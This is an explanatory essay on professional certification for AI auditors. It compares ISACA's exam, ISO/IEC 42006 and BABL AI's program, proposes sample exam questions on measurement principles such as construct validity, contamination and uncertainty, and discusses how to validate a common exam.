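ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) to people who already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes, according to ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* (2025). The outline in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33% of the weight to governance and risk, 46% to AI operations, and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. Testing techniques are one of seven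 topics under operations, so if ISACA divides the operations questions evenly among those topics, about six of the 90 questions concern how to test an AI system.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes companies use to manage their AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the standard's competence rules. Auditors need university-level education or the equivalent, four years of work in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training, and recent audit experience. They don't need to know how to judge an evaluation. This is reasonable, because they certify the company's management and not its models, and the certificate must state that it doesn't authorize product labels.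 But a customer who hears that "AI auditors" have approved a company may not know that the approval doesn't cover its models.

BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms and trains auditors, comes closest to covering the principles. The table compares the two syllabuses and the standard with the competencies in BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024).

| Topic | ISACA's exam | ISO/IEC 42006 | BABL AI's program |
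|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, law and risk | A third of the exam | AI law, risk and impact assessment | Two of the five courses |
| How AI systems work | Data, development and supervision | Terminology, life cycle and data science | Types of model, training and basic code |
| Audit process | Planning, sampling, evidence and reports | Principles of auditing | Independence, evidence and levels of assurance |
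| Construct validity | Not named | Not named | Internal, external and "substantive" validity |
| Elicitation | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Contamination and evaluation awareness | Not named | Not named | Not named, but includes the purposes of training and test data |
| Reporting uncertainty | Not named | Not named | Standard errors and hypothesis tests |

ISACA may still ask about some of these principles under "testing techniques", since its outline gives only headings.

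A working group led by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN created the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors' Audit Body of Knowledge. In June 2025, the association held a closed-door meeting in Seville with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and a European Commission research center. A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) gives the text the participants adopted. It lists gaps in the field, including limited agreement on auditors' qualifications and "an absence of consensus methods, metrics, benchmarks, and auditing procedures," but not the contents of the body of knowledge. The participants planned to start with "minimum viable audit" frameworks and metrics for different uses of AI. Metrics for particular uses will probably need frequent revision. While auditors have no agreed benchmarks, they also need a way to judge whichever benchmark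 a developer has chosen.

Britain is still deciding what AI auditors need to know. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that the quality of existing certifications was hard to judge and that no nationally accredited organization issued any of them. The government therefore set up a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing, which launched in June 2026 and is due to produce a skills and competencies framework in its first year. Its members include the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which has long experience with uncertainty. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, the head of policy at BCS gives basic statistics and Bayesian probability as examples of what assurance work requires. These are hopeful signs for one of the four principles, but they don't show whether the framework will cover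 the other three.

### What practitioners want from a profession

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, asked practitioners what a profession would need. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on 15 semi-structured interviews held between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, and people who write standards or run training programs.

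Interviewees broadly agreed that AI assurance, which includes auditing, requires technical and legal knowledge and an understanding of risk management. Many considered data science and statistics critical. They disagreed about how to turn these areas into specific skills, and generally preferred a team of specialists to individuals who know a little of everything. A team could audit an evaluation better than one person, but at least one member would have to understand measurement, which a good programmer or lawyer may never have studied.

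Nearly everyone wanted common standards, but many thought the existing ones were too vague or too easy to satisfy. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount." New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, specifies how to measure bias but does not address whether the software is accurate.

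Certification raised a similar problem. One interviewee wanted it to be general enough to imply competence as the field changes, but "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all." Interviewees also disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organizations.

Groves and colleagues make seven recommendations. The three most relevant here are to separate the skills that all practitioners need, including basic statistics, from specialized ones, to offer certification in modular tracks, and to write both general standards and standards for particular kinds of system. The other four concern public funding for training, support for organizations that deploy AI, attention to clients' business needs, and professional ethics.

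Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that their interviewees' incentives may conflict. The people they thank include the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, which both certify auditors. The study is useful evidence of what practitioners believe, but it didn't test whether certified auditors do better work.

### Questions that name no tool

Examiners can write questions on all four principles without mentioning a current model or benchmark. This one is about construct validity:

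> A model chose the correct diagnosis from four options in 92% of 500 written cases. Its developer says it can decide which callers to a medical helpline need an ambulance. What are the main weaknesses in this argument, and what evidence would address them?

A good answer would point out that the written cases supply the relevant facts, whereas a frightened caller may leave them out and the model would have to ask. It would also note that the test counts all mistakes equally, and that all 40 cases the model got wrong could have been emergencies. The candidate might propose simulated calls, with a separate count of missed emergencies. An answer that says only "the cases may not be representative" deserves little credit, because a candidate could write that about any test.

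A question on elicitation could ask candidates to choose between two results:

> Two laboratories gave the same model the same 100 hacking tasks. One reports a success rate of 20% and the other 55%. You are auditing the claim that criminals with little money could not use the model for such tasks. What would you ask the laboratories, and which result matters more?

Candidates should ask about each laboratory's instructions, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and safeguards. The second laboratory's 55% matters more, unless it used more resources than these criminals would have or inflated its score by tuning the settings on the same tasks. Averaging the scores to 37.5% is wrong because a criminal would copy whichever method worked.

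For contamination and evaluation awareness, candidates could correct a colleague:

> A model scores 85% on a test published two years ago and 70% on new, private questions of the same kind. A colleague concludes that the model memorized 15% of the old test, and that it can't have recognized the new questions as a test. Is either conclusion right?

Neither conclusion follows. Suppose the model had memorized a share *m* of the old questions, and got all of those right and 70% of the rest. Then

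m + 0.7(1 − m) = 0.85,

which makes *m* 0.5, so the model would have memorized half of the old test. The new questions could also just be harder. To check, the candidate could suggest giving both tests to a model whose training ended before the old test came out. As for the second conclusion, a question can look like a test question even if nobody has published it.

The last question is about uncertainty:

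> An agent attempted each of ten office tasks ten times. It always succeeded at nine of them and always failed at the other. The evaluator reports a 90% success rate on office work, with a margin of error of 6 points. Is the margin right, and would 100 more runs of these tasks help?

The evaluator has treated 100 runs as 100 independent results. For a claim about office work in general, there are only ten independent results, one per task. A 95% Wilson interval for nine successes out of ten extends from about 60% to 98%. Adding new tasks would narrow the interval, but repeating the same ones wouldn't. The best candidates would also ask how the evaluator chose the tasks, because no formula can correct for choosing easy ones.

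By contrast, this question would go out of date within a year:

> Which coding benchmark does OpenAI recommend in place of SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-Bench Pro was the right answer in February 2026 but not by the end of the year. A better exam question would ask what an auditor should check before accepting any replacement for a contaminated benchmark. The answer would include whether the new tasks are sound and whether they have leaked.

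Examiners can often fix a dated question by removing the model's name. The sample case in BABL AI's handbook is about software that ranks job applicants with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. The software scores how similar each résumé is to the job description, and exam candidates could analyze that method just as well without knowing which model it used.

### Recall, calculation and judgment

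Recall questions are the easiest to write and mark, but a candidate can define contamination correctly and still miss it in a report. Calculation questions, like the one about the memorized share, test more understanding and have a single right answer. But they tell candidates what to calculate, whereas an auditor has to notice without prompting that the 100 runs cover only ten tasks.

To test judgment, examiners could give candidates an unfamiliar evaluation report with several planted faults and ask which of its claims the evidence supports. ISACA's exam allows an average of 100 seconds per question, enough for a definition or a short calculation but not for reading a report. BABL AI's exam is closer to such a test, with case studies and about 40 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The general certification rules that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on go further in one respect by requiring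 an experienced evaluator to watch a new auditor at work.

A judgment exam needs careful marking, or candidates will learn to criticize everything. Suppose a report has 5 faults and 15 sound features. A candidate who objects to all 20 has found every fault but shown no judgment. Examiners could instead use

score = share of faults found − share of sound features wrongly criticized.

That candidate would score 0, while one who found four of the faults and wrongly criticized three sound features would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Examiners should also give more marks for finding faults that affect the conclusion. If a report claims that a model cannot do something, a candidate who spends a page on leaked answers and one line on a broken tool has emphasized the wrong fault.

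### Whether to introduce a common exam now

Supporters of a common exam can point out that auditors work without one and that the quality of audits suffers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found no consensus on how to perform audits and warned that this could make their quality inconsistent. Delaying a common exam wouldn't stop others from certifying auditors, since ISACA and BABL AI already do, and neither lists elicitation in its syllabus. A common exam on the four principles could improve on those certifications, and its writers wouldn't have to predict which benchmarks will matter next year.

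The case for waiting is that the exam might certify people who understand the principles but can't apply them to the most advanced systems. The British government concluded in its roadmap that setting a professional standard immediately "may be premature", and that certifying particular assurance processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues estimated that evaluation practices for autonomous agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. This is one person's guess about practices, which could change a great deal while the principles stayed the same, but auditors need to know the practices too. For instance, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 in one agent framework than in another. An auditor who knew only the principles would have asked whether the framework suited the model, but might not have known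 whether the developer's answer was right.

Groves and colleagues also warn that people with a general certificate may overestimate their abilities and approve systems that are unsafe in a specialized field. Experienced practitioners may not bother with certification, so the certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

These risks depend a good deal on what the certificate allows its holder to do. BABL AI describes its training as preparation for working under a more experienced auditor, and a common exam could at first qualify people only for supervised work. Passing the four sample questions would be good evidence that someone can spot a badly supported claim, but much weaker evidence that they are qualified to approve a developer's claim that a new model cannot carry out a cyberattack. That would require a specialized track and supervised practice. Limiting new auditors to supervised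 work would be hard if there were too few experienced auditors to supervise them.

### Evidence that could settle it

Agreement among examiners would be the easiest evidence to collect. Two examiners could mark the same scripts separately and compare who passed. If each passed 60% of the candidates and they agreed only as well as the expert reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study of benchmarks (a kappa of 0.524), they would reach different verdicts on about 23% of them, which is too many for an exam that decides careers. Examiners could also agree and still reward the wrong skills, so agreement alone wouldn't justify the exam.

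The more important test is how well certified auditors do on later cases. Researchers could collect evaluation reports written after the exam whose faults have since come to light, then count how many of those faults certified and uncertified auditors find. Suppose the true rates are 75% and 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need

2.8² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.15² ≈ 149

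independent judgments per group. If each auditor looked for ten faults, and results from the same auditor had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8 and each group would need about 42 auditors. A professional body could afford such a study.

The comparison would be misleading if better auditors were more likely to take the exam. If the training course had more applicants than places, the organizers could choose by lottery and use those who missed out as the comparison group. The comparison should include some reports on kinds of system that the course didn't cover. If the trained auditors did better on those as well, supporters of a common exam would have strong evidence for a stable core. If they did better only on reports like the ones they had practiced on, the critics would be right that the knowledge was too thin.

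Researchers would also have to repeat the study as AI systems change. Examiners could record how many questions they had to rewrite or drop at each revision, and why. The privacy association IAPP already numbers and dates the versions of its syllabus for AI governance professionals, as in the *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). If an audit exam did the same, anyone could check after a few years whether the questions on principles had lasted longer than those on tools.
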